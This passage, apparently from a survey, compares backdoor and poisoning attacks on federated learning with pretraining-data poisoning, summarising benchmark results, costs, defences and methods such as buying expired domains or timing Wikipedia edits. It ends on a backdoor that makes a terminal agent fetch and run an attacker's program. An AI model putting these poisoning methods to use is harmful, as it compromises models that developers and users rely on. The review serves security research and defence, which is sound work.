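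On MNIST, the split trigger still worked on 89 per cent of inputs 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21 per cent for an ordinary trigger. This comparison may overstate the split trigger's advantage, since the split attack used four scaled updates in four different rounds and the ordinary attack used only one. In a separate test of attacks without scaling, Xie and colleagues had the server select all the malicious clients in every round.

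*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses rare natural inputs, called edge cases, as backdoor triggers. One of its backdoors makes a CIFAR-10 model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many planes but none in that airline's colours, so honest clients have no data that would correct the model. An unaltered photo of a Southwest plane can trigger the backdoor. Malicious clients could plant it when they made up only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the total, and sometimes they needed only to train on mislabelled data, without tampering with their updates.

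The attack weakened when honest clients held some of the same pictures with correct labels, though it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. Defences can prevent this correction. When Wang and colleagues gave Southwest pictures to ten honest clients as well as to the attacker, the Krum defence never selected an update from the attacker or from those ten clients, whose data could have repaired the model.

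*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that relies on weights honest clients barely change, instead of on rare inputs. In a typical round, honest clients change a small fraction of the weights a lot and the rest very little. The malicious client finds the weights that moved most in the previous round and trains the backdoor into the others, where honest training takes longer to undo it. Suppose the backdoor depends on shifting a weight by 0.3. Honest training could reverse that in three rounds if it moves the weight by 0.1 per round, but would need 3,000 rounds if it moves the weight by 0.0001.

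Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until the success rate falls below 50 per cent. On next-word prediction, a backdoor triggered by one common word had a lifespan of 32 rounds when planted in the usual way and 122 with Neurotoxin. For a three-word trigger, the figures were 78 and 123. In one test with 100 clients per round, only 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious, and Neurotoxin still raised the lifespan from 56 rounds to 154. The server limited the size of updates throughout, so these backdoors did not depend on the huge updates used in model replacement. When the server added a little random noise to the model, however, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary attack's fell from 17 to 13.

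### BackFed: the same conditions for every attack

These results are difficult to compare because each group chose its own number of malicious clients, selection pattern and data. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that applies the same tests to the attacks and defences.

The attacker controls 10 per cent of the clients, and the server selects clients at random. The attack begins after the model has converged. For 300 rounds, every selected malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 training examples. The attacker then stops, and training continues for another 300 rounds to test how long the backdoor lasts. Each malicious client holds different data. The server can see individual updates but has no clean data of its own. Under the plain mean, it weights every client equally, so that no client gains influence by claiming to hold more examples.

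The main tests used CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The CIFAR-10 tests had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The FEMNIST tests had 3,550 clients, each holding one person's handwriting, and 30 took part in each round. On average, then, one malicious client took part in each round on CIFAR-10 and three on FEMNIST.

Dao and colleagues compared five kinds of trigger: a fixed patch, a patch split among clients as in DBA, edge cases, and two that the attacker optimises against the current shared model. The last two are A3FL, which adjusts the pixels of a small patch, and IBA, which trains a second neural network to generate the trigger.

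The tables include four defences not yet described. RFA uses an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. Robust learning rate (RLR) can reverse the step for a weight when clients disagree on its direction of change. Norm clipping shrinks any update above a set size.

Each cell shows the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, followed by the backdoor's lifespan in rounds. A lifespan of 299 means that the backdoor was still working when the test ended.

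CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Fixed patch | Split patch | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58 / 263 | 38 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 97 / 299 | 100 / 299 |
| Median | 60 / 6 | 16 / 0 | 51 / 26 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 299 |
| RFA | 81 / 70 | 62 / 3 | 54 / 39 | 99 / 297 | 100 / 299 |
| Trimmed mean | 83 / 20 | 42 / 0 | 57 / 15 | 100 / 292 | 100 / 299 |
| Krum | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 32 / 3 | 100 / 299 |
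| FoolsGold | 87 / 30 | 23 / 0 | 15 / 2 | 100 / 126 | 100 / 299 |
| RLR | 11 / 97 | 23 / 10 | 3 / 133 | 65 / 28 | 61 / 68 |
| Norm clipping | 49 / 127 | 10 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 90 / 299 | 100 / 299 |

FEMNIST:

| Defence | Fixed patch | Split patch | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 65 / 48 | 0 / 0 | 92 / 198 | 60 / 40 | 98 / 299 |
| Median | 26 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 89 / 50 | 54 / 3 | 100 / 299 |
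| RFA | 99 / 156 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 139 | 99 / 207 | 100 / 299 |
| Trimmed mean | 86 / 49 | 0 / 0 | 93 / 36 | 86 / 64 | 100 / 299 |
| Krum | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 132 | 3 / 0 | 100 / 299 |
| FoolsGold | 98 / 130 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 86 | 97 / 175 | 100 / 299 |
| RLR | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 74 / 299 |
| Norm clipping | 67 / 51 | 0 / 0 | 94 / 184 | 65 / 78 | 98 / 299 |

The fixed patch succeeded more often under several robust rules than under the plain mean. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean raised the success rate from 58 to 83 per cent, although the backdoor faded much sooner after the attack. Dao and colleagues attribute the weakness of such rules to the small share of poisoned examples, which makes malicious updates only subtly different from honest ones.

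Krum did well against patches, which seems to conflict with the results of Bhagoji and colleagues. But the malicious client in their experiments shaped its update to stay close to honest clients' updates, while the clients in these tests only poisoned their data. Krum also failed against edge cases on FEMNIST.

RLR had the lowest attack success rates on FEMNIST, but in training without any attack it reduced clean accuracy to 27.9 per cent, compared with 74.8 under the plain mean. Clean accuracy was 10.2 per cent under FoolsGold and 54.1 under the median. On CIFAR-10, RLR's average attack success rates were low, but the rates varied widely between rounds, and each of the five attacks reached 100 per cent in at least one round.

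The figures for IBA overstate the damage done to training. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model on up to 60 per cent of inputs before any poisoning. These triggers partly exploit weaknesses that any model has, so the effect of the poisoning is the difference between the success rates before and after it, which on CIFAR-10 may be as little as 40 points.

When all the malicious clients attempted model replacement by sending scaled updates in a single round, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.4 per cent under the plain mean and 75.8 per cent under Krum, which chose one of the scaled updates because they lay close together. The rate was only 0.8 per cent under the trimmed mean and zero under norm clipping. Slow poisoning over many rounds, which had looked ineffective in 2018, was thus the more dangerous attack against a server with these simple defences.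 *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice. Without such defences the backdoor can last, and on two text tasks its success rate stayed above 95 per cent for 200 rounds after the attack ended.

Dao and colleagues also tested six methods that try to detect and discard malicious updates. Multi-Krum did best on CIFAR-10, where it caught more than 80 per cent of the malicious updates and cut the success rate of the fixed patch to 12 per cent. The benchmark helped by supplying the number of malicious updates in each round. A3FL still succeeded on 61 per cent of inputs and IBA on all of them.

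The most important assumption is that 10 per cent of clients are dishonest, which means one hospital in a consortium of ten but 100,000 phones in a system of a million.

### Errors in the earlier experiments

While rebuilding the attacks, Dao and colleagues found mistakes in the published code. For most attacks, the code added the trigger after rescaling the picture for the network. A real attacker can only change the picture before any such processing.

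Another error in the official A3FL code let the pixel values of triggered pictures range from −2 to 2. Valid inputs in that setup lie between 0 and 1, so the trigger could be far more intense than any real image. Dao and colleagues report that the attack became significantly less effective once they fixed this, but they give no before-and-after figures. A3FL still reached 97 per cent on CIFAR-10 in their main results. On FEMNIST it reached 60 per cent, slightly less than a plain fixed patch, and they attribute this to the small grey pictures, which leave little room for optimising a trigger.

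The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detectors, contained a faulty version of DeepSight, one of the detectors it was reported to beat. The fault made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates. The Neurotoxin code used the same poisoned data for training and testing, which can make a backdoor look more reliable than it would be on new inputs.

Two of the earlier attacks also depended on favourable conditions. DBA did worse than a fixed patch of the same size on both datasets, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues had found. When the server picks clients at random, clients holding different fragments of the trigger seldom take part together, so the model rarely learns the fragments at the same time. DBA regained much of its strength when Dao and colleagues restored the original selection pattern. Neurotoxin worked better when all malicious clients shared one dataset. With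 different data, each client picked different weights to hide the backdoor in, and together they covered more of the weights that honest clients use.

These corrections weaken the claims for particular attacks more than they weaken the general case. Under the plain mean, a fixed patch, the oldest and simplest trigger, still succeeded on more than half of the inputs in both datasets.

### What a client can see

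A malicious client sees the current model whenever it takes part in training and can adapt its attack, which someone who only supplies data to a centralised run normally cannot do. Several attacks depend on this access. A client can tell when the model is close to convergence, which is when model replacement works best. Neurotoxin uses the last change in the model to find weights that changed little, and A3FL and IBA tune their triggers to the current model. A client can also test whether its backdoor has faded and plant it again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that by doing this, an attacker with fewer than 1 per cent of the clients could keep the model from unlearning a backdoor.

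Bhagoji and colleagues measured one of these advantages. Their malicious client used earlier versions of the shared model to estimate what the other clients would send next, and adjusted its own update accordingly. In the better-hidden version of the attack, the estimate raised the model's third-round confidence in the wrong label from 0.34 to 0.89. Without the estimate, confidence still reached 0.88 one round later, so the main benefit was speed.

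The client's knowledge dates from the last round it took part in, and Bhagoji and colleagues note that the estimate becomes harder when many rounds have passed since then. The advantage is therefore much greater for a hospital in a consortium than for a phone that seldom takes part.

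## The case that deployed federated systems are hard to poison

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker 10 to 20 per cent of the clients, and often let the attacker take part in every round. Some researchers, several of them at Google, argue that nobody could gain that much control over a large commercial service, and that simple defences are enough against a weaker attacker. The opposite view remains common. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) consider poisoning much more likely in federated learning, because any client can insert bad data and privacy rules make it hard to spot. They also cite Bhagoji and colleagues' finding that averaging can dilute poisoned data.

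### Norm clipping and weak noise

Model replacement depends on an oversized update, so the simplest defence is to limit size. The size of an update is its norm, ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In norm clipping, the server sets a bound M and replaces each update Δₖ with

Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

An update whose norm exceeds the bound M is scaled down to norm M without changing its direction, and any other update stays as it is. For example, with a bound of 2.5, the update (3, 4), which has a norm of 5, becomes (1.5, 2).

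If the server then averages n updates with equal weight, one client can move the shared model in any direction, but by at most M/n in a round. With 30 clients and M = 3, the limit is 0.1. An attacker whose backdoored model is a distance of 1 from the shared one needs at least ten rounds to get there, instead of one, and honest clients pull the model back in the meantime.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s only when they were written by 30 chosen people, about 300 images in all. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the same images. The attacker knew the bound and trained a backdoor to fit within it.

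With one attacker in every round (3.3 per cent of all clients), the backdoor survived when the norm of each update was clipped to 5. Clipping to 3 stopped it with almost no effect on clean accuracy, because about 90 per cent of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds. The number of attackers mattered as much as the bound, and even without clipping, the attack weakened once fewer than 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

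Sun and colleagues also had the server add a little random noise to every weight after clipping. The technique comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a model can reveal about any one participant, but they used much less noise than privacy requires. Combined with a clipping bound of 5, the noise weakened the backdoor further with little loss of accuracy, presumably because clipping limits an attacker to small changes in the weights, which noise easily obscures.

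The results are weaker on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found that a bound of 5 with weak noise cut the attack success rate from about 88 to 16 per cent. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time with a bound of 10. On a set of tweets, a bound of 15 left the rate at 43 per cent, and adding noise lowered it only to 35. Tighter bounds might have lowered these rates, but they also restrict honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. With milder settings, the attack worked if the attacker controlled 5 per cent of the participants in a round, which would be 325 phones in a Gboard round of 6,500.

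In the BackFed benchmark, norm clipping also did little to stop backdoors triggered by rare inputs. Wang and colleagues proposed these backdoors in a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning".

Clipping conflicts with secure aggregation, as do other rules that need individual updates. Clients could instead prove cryptographically that their updates lie within the bound. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

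### How often the server picks an attacker

Random selection limits how many rounds an attacker can influence. If the server picks n of N clients at random, each client takes part in a given round with probability n/N. With 100 clients and ten per round, a single compromised client takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds. Sun and colleagues regard ten million phones, with up to 1,000 per round, as more realistic for a mobile service. Each phone then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked per round, and at most about a one in four chance of taking part at all over 3,000 rounds.

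Selection prevents the attacker from deciding when their phones take part, or how many do so together. It does not reduce the attacker's average share of updates. Someone with 1,000 of those ten million phones would have one selected in roughly every tenth round, and would still supply 0.01 per cent of all updates.

This matters for attacks that need several clients at once, such as DBA. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider a system with 100 clients and ten per round. They calculate that an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in 99 per cent of rounds must control 71 of the 100. This treats the ten draws as independent. In fact the server does not pick the same client twice in a round, so the exact probability is

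P(at least 4) = Σ C(K, j) · C(100 − K, 10 − j) / C(100, 10), summed over j = 4 to 10

where K is the number of compromised clients and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The smallest K that gives 99 per cent is 69, so the correction barely changes the point.

| Compromised clients out of 100 | Average per round | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
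| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | none |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 69 | 6.9 | nearly all | 99% |

Chen and colleagues also point out that any single client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients would have at least one of them in each of the five rounds about 13 per cent of the time. One client per round is enough for many attacks, including model replacement.

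### What control of a large service would cost

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made the most detailed case that real services are safe from untargeted attacks. Earlier work had typically assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients were malicious, in systems of 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of them would control 250 million phones.

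Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.01 per cent of clients for an attacker who falsifies updates, because this means breaking into each device. They put it at 0.1 per cent for an attacker who only feeds devices false data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from observed attacks. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and bypass their security, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones, then evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone with such a network could earn more by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Buying 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before wages, which would deter most criminals but not necessarily a state.

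They then tested attacks at these levels on FEMNIST with 34,000 simulated clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000 and Purchase with 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. Their introduction gives these accuracies for a server that uses the plain mean:

| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
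| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures need some care because the results section gives different losses, about 5 points from false data and 2 from false updates. The CIFAR-10 figures do too, because 0.01 per cent of 1,000 clients is only a tenth of a client.

More importantly, accuracy here means the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Under the plain mean, as the paper notes, a single client that sends an enormous update stops the model from learning any more. With 0.01 per cent of clients malicious and 50 chosen per round, the chance that at least one attacker appears during the 500 rounds on FEMNIST is roughly 90 per cent. The accuracy in the table may therefore come from a round before the attacker appeared. An operator who tests the model regularly and keeps old copies could still use the version from that round. Cao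 and Gong (2022) raise a similar objection in *MPAF*, that an attacker whom the server picks near the end of training can badly damage the final model.

The evidence is stronger for servers with some defence. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the realistic limits reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients sending false updates, ten times their limit. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping.

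Those who argue that deployed federated systems are hard to poison favour clipping because it takes little computation. For 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while clipping has to compute only 5,000 norms. Clipping even did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST when 10 per cent of clients were malicious. Limiting the number of examples each client may use also worked well against false data.

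Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves argue that even a small loss can matter. A fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent would give a competitor an advantage, and the victim might never notice because it would not know what accuracy was possible. By that standard, some of the losses under the plain mean are serious, so the claim that real services are safe depends largely on their using a defence.

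### Institutions instead of phones

Arguments that rely on having millions of phones don't apply to a consortium of hospitals or banks. Members usually take part in every round, so random selection offers no protection. Clipping each update to a maximum size M still limits one member in ten to shifting the model by M/10 per round, but that member can push in the same direction each round.

For consortia, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on law and security practice instead. Members sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and risk criminal liability if they hack a partner. They therefore dismiss false updates as impractical in this setting and do not test them. They do test false data, in a simulation of 50 institutions where some customers or patients supply bad records. The bad records had a negligible effect even when updates were combined with a plain mean, whether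 the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The simulation is good evidence about dishonest customers, but it does not show how much damage a dishonest or hacked member could do.

### Fake clients

The cost estimates assume that an attacker must take over real devices. Cao and Gong argue that it is much cheaper to invent clients, since one computer can run many simulated Android phones. Their attack, MPAF, needs no training data. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for instance one with random weights, and every fake client sends

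λ(w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current shared model and λ is a large number, a million by default. Because the target never changes, the shifts add up over the rounds, which *FedGraM* (2025), a paper on defending against untargeted attacks, gives as the reason that MPAF is so persistent.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients. Adding ten fake clients reduced a model trained with the plain mean to random guessing on all three datasets. With 100 fake clients, their attack cut accuracy on Purchase by 32 points under the trimmed mean, while two simpler attacks cut it by at most 4. The damage was about the same whether the server picked 1 per cent of clients per round or all of them, which supports the point that random selection leaves the attacker's average share unchanged.

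Clipping helped only partly. When it was combined with the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy under attack at any clipping bound tested was 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for an unattacked model without clipping. Tighter bounds narrowed the gap in accuracy between the attacked and unattacked models, but mostly by making the unattacked model less accurate.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the price of fake and compromised clients. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app, so a compromised client with real data costs $100. They also tested a mixture, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to fake clients, which can then craft more damaging updates. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10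 with norm clipping at a bound of 0.5 and 10 per cent of clients malicious. Accuracy is again the highest in any round.

| Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% |

In a similar setup, Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 86.6 per cent without an attack. Five real clients and about a hundred fake ones therefore did nearly as much damage as 100 real ones.

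These prices apply to a system with about 1,000 clients. To make up 10 per cent of a system with a million genuine clients, an attacker would need about 111,000 fake ones, and the cost would rise in proportion. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the service would not admit them anyway, because Android can check that a device is genuine. They say a company that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that fake clients cannot get into Gboard or Siri in large numbers, but they see the danger in apps built on less secure third-party software, in social networks with many fake accounts, and in devices such as traffic cameras and wi-fi routers, which criminals often control already.

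### Six backdoors under practical conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not study backdoors. Chen and colleagues tested six of them, using FedAvg without any defence. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Malicious clients could learn from each other's updates but not from those of honest clients.

Chen and colleagues ran six attacks: DBA, edge cases, A3FL, model replacement, Neurotoxin and CerP, in which several attackers coordinate so that each update looks harmless. They ran all six on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. They ran all but A3FL and CerP on two text datasets, IMDB (film reviews) and AGNews (news articles), and on two tabular datasets, Purchase-100 and Texas-100 (hospital records).

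The experiments covered two conditions. In the ideal condition, clients had equal computing power, reliable connections and similar data, except in FEMNIST, which kept its natural division by writer. In the practical condition, data varied between clients, slower devices trained for fewer passes, and some updates never reached the server.

Their main measure averages the attack success rate over the last 10 per cent of rounds, instead of taking the final round alone. They call it backdoor specificity accuracy:

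BSA = average of ASRₜ over the last 10 per cent of rounds

Here ASRₜ is the attack success rate after round t. A companion measure, BSV, is the standard deviation of that rate over the same rounds, although its name includes the word "variance". If the rate alternates between 0 and 100 per cent, BSA and BSV are both 50. If it stays at 50, BSA is still 50 but BSV is zero. Measuring only the final round could give either 0 or 100 for the alternating attack. Chen and colleagues measure clean accuracy in the same way, to see whether an attack would be noticeable.

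Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the data:

- On Texas-100, edge cases remained consistently effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse at every share of malicious clients.
- On Purchase-100, model replacement was largely ineffective. DBA had a high success rate at one particular share of malicious clients, but clean accuracy collapsed at the same point, which would have given the attack away.
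- On CIFAR-10, IMDB and AGNews, several attacks still had high success rates. The stronger attacks on the two text datasets also did little harm to clean accuracy.

Attack success rates often varied widely between rounds on the image and tabular datasets, and adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstate the risk, but that backdoors remain a real threat.

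The comparison doesn't show how much of the change comes from random selection. The paper defines its two conditions by differences in data, devices and connections, although it also gives irregular participation as a reason for the weaker results. The result for model replacement is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues say they exclude scaled updates as unrealistic, but model replacement works by scaling an update, and they don't report what factor they used, if any. They also implemented a range of Byzantine attacks but left out the results as incomplete, so the study has no measurements of untargeted damage.

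### Defences in federated learning software

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms. Eleven list no defence against poisoning, including those from Google, Microsoft, Huawei, ByteDance and Baidu. The other three, IBM's platform, Flower and Alibaba's FederatedScope, all offer Krum. Some of the platforms only simulate federated learning for research, but six of the eight that can run real deployments list no defence.

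This weakens Shejwalkar and colleagues' case, since their best results depend on a server that at least clips updates. However, nine of the eleven platforms without a listed defence support differential privacy, which in federated learning often involves clipping each update and adding noise. Operators who turn it on for privacy may also get some protection against poisoning.

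## The case that centralised training is more exposed: poisoned data

To attack a large federated service, someone has to obtain devices, get them past security checks and wait for the server to pick them. An attacker can skip these steps by poisoning the data for a centralised run, because developers of large models collect text and images from the web, where anyone can publish. The attacker only has to put something online and wait for a crawler to copy it. The developer then trains on it along with the rest of the data.

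A poisoned web page can also end up in several models, because many developers start from the same source, whereas a malicious client in federated learning reaches only the model it helps to train. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). It supplies all of FineWeb and DCLM, two other public corpora.

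The argument holds only if a small amount of poison is enough, its effect survives later training, and the poison gets into the corpus. Researchers have measured the first two directly but have mostly assumed or estimated the third.

### How a data backdoor forms

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration of data poisoning in *BadNets* (2017). They copied some pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals, and gave the copies a false label. They then trained a network on the originals and the altered copies. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label to at least 99.91 per cent of pictures with the bright pixel.

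A poisoned picture of a 7 differs from a correctly labelled one only in the bright pixel, so the network can easily fit both by linking that pixel to the false label. During gradient descent, each poisoned picture strengthens this link, and clean pictures do little to weaken it because the pixel is dark in them. Gu and colleagues found filters in the trained network that responded specifically to the trigger.

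The researchers repeated the attack on photographs of American traffic signs, with a trigger the size of a sticky note. The network read more than 90 per cent of marked stop signs as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3 points. The backdoor also partly survived further training. After the researchers retrained the network's last layers on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on unmarked signs and 61.6 per cent on marked ones. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent respectively.

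This attacker had much more control than someone who publishes a web page. Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer, and they sometimes adjusted the learning rate or batch size to make the attack work. They also report that their attack on digit recognition worked when poisoned images made up "only 10%" of the training set, a share that no outsider could plausibly reach in a web-scale corpus.

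### Ways into a web-scale dataset

In later experiments, researchers needed far less poisoned data, but they still assumed that the attacker could change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do so.

The first attack exploited image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images later, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain decides which images it returns. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought some expired domains themselves, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. To estimate the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of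 LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the attacker's chosen picture as intended in 60 per cent of cases.

The second attack exploited the copies of Wikipedia that its operators publish twice a month. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the copying process reaches an article stays in that copy for good. The process went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to match. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could alter 6.5 per cent of the documents in the English edition, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that.

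Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the first method and found none. The maintainers of six image datasets have since published digital fingerprints of the images, so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. This check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had time to correct it. None of these defences works for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

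### A constant number instead of a constant share

Early experiments on poisoning pretraining data gave the attacker a fixed share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then gave the models clean post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it reveal its instructions, and the third, which needed no trigger, biased it towards a false claim or a particular product. The gibberish attack persisted even at a poison rate of 0.001 per cent. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist through post-training.

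If an attack must poison a constant share of the training data, it gets harder as corpora grow. A share of 0.1 per cent is 12 million tokens in a corpus of 12 billion, and 5.5 billion tokens in the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3. If the attack needs only a constant number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same, and a larger corpus offers more places to insert them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested which is true by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including some of every size, saw about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Under that rule, the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were all of the two smaller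 sizes and saw either half or twice as much text per weight. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The attack failed with 100. The models wrote gibberish when they saw the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They regarded an increase of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. Their total of 420,000 tokens was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

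As with the bright pixel, the likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any remaining dilution.

A second backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, followed the same pattern. Its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The model needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor.

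The figure of 250 has a narrow basis. Writing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor survives post-training. Their models were trained on at most about 40 tokens per weight, whereas Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 in pretraining alone. More complicated behaviour may need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor that made a model misuse its software tools. It also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no attempt with fewer than 750 examples worked.

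General damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on corpora with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The results fit a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted to the results and vary with the model's size and the length of training. If a were 1, a tenth of the poison would do a tenth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that a would normally be 2 if the loss depended smoothly on ε. The weights would then shift in proportion to ε, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage would grow with the square of that shift. The measured exponents are not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest this may be because a model learns much of what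 it knows from rare examples.

Whatever the exponent, the damage approaches zero as the poisoned share of the training data shrinks. An attacker who wants to degrade a centrally trained model's general performance must therefore supply a sizeable part of its corpus, while a single Byzantine client can ruin a model trained with plain FedAvg. The argument that centralised training is more exposed rests mainly on backdoor attacks.

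### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training process. They built agents that carry out users' requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program even long after the model's release.

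Hu and colleagues trained models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each saw 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Three stages of post-training on clean data followed:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on example answers, about half of them to terminal tasks.
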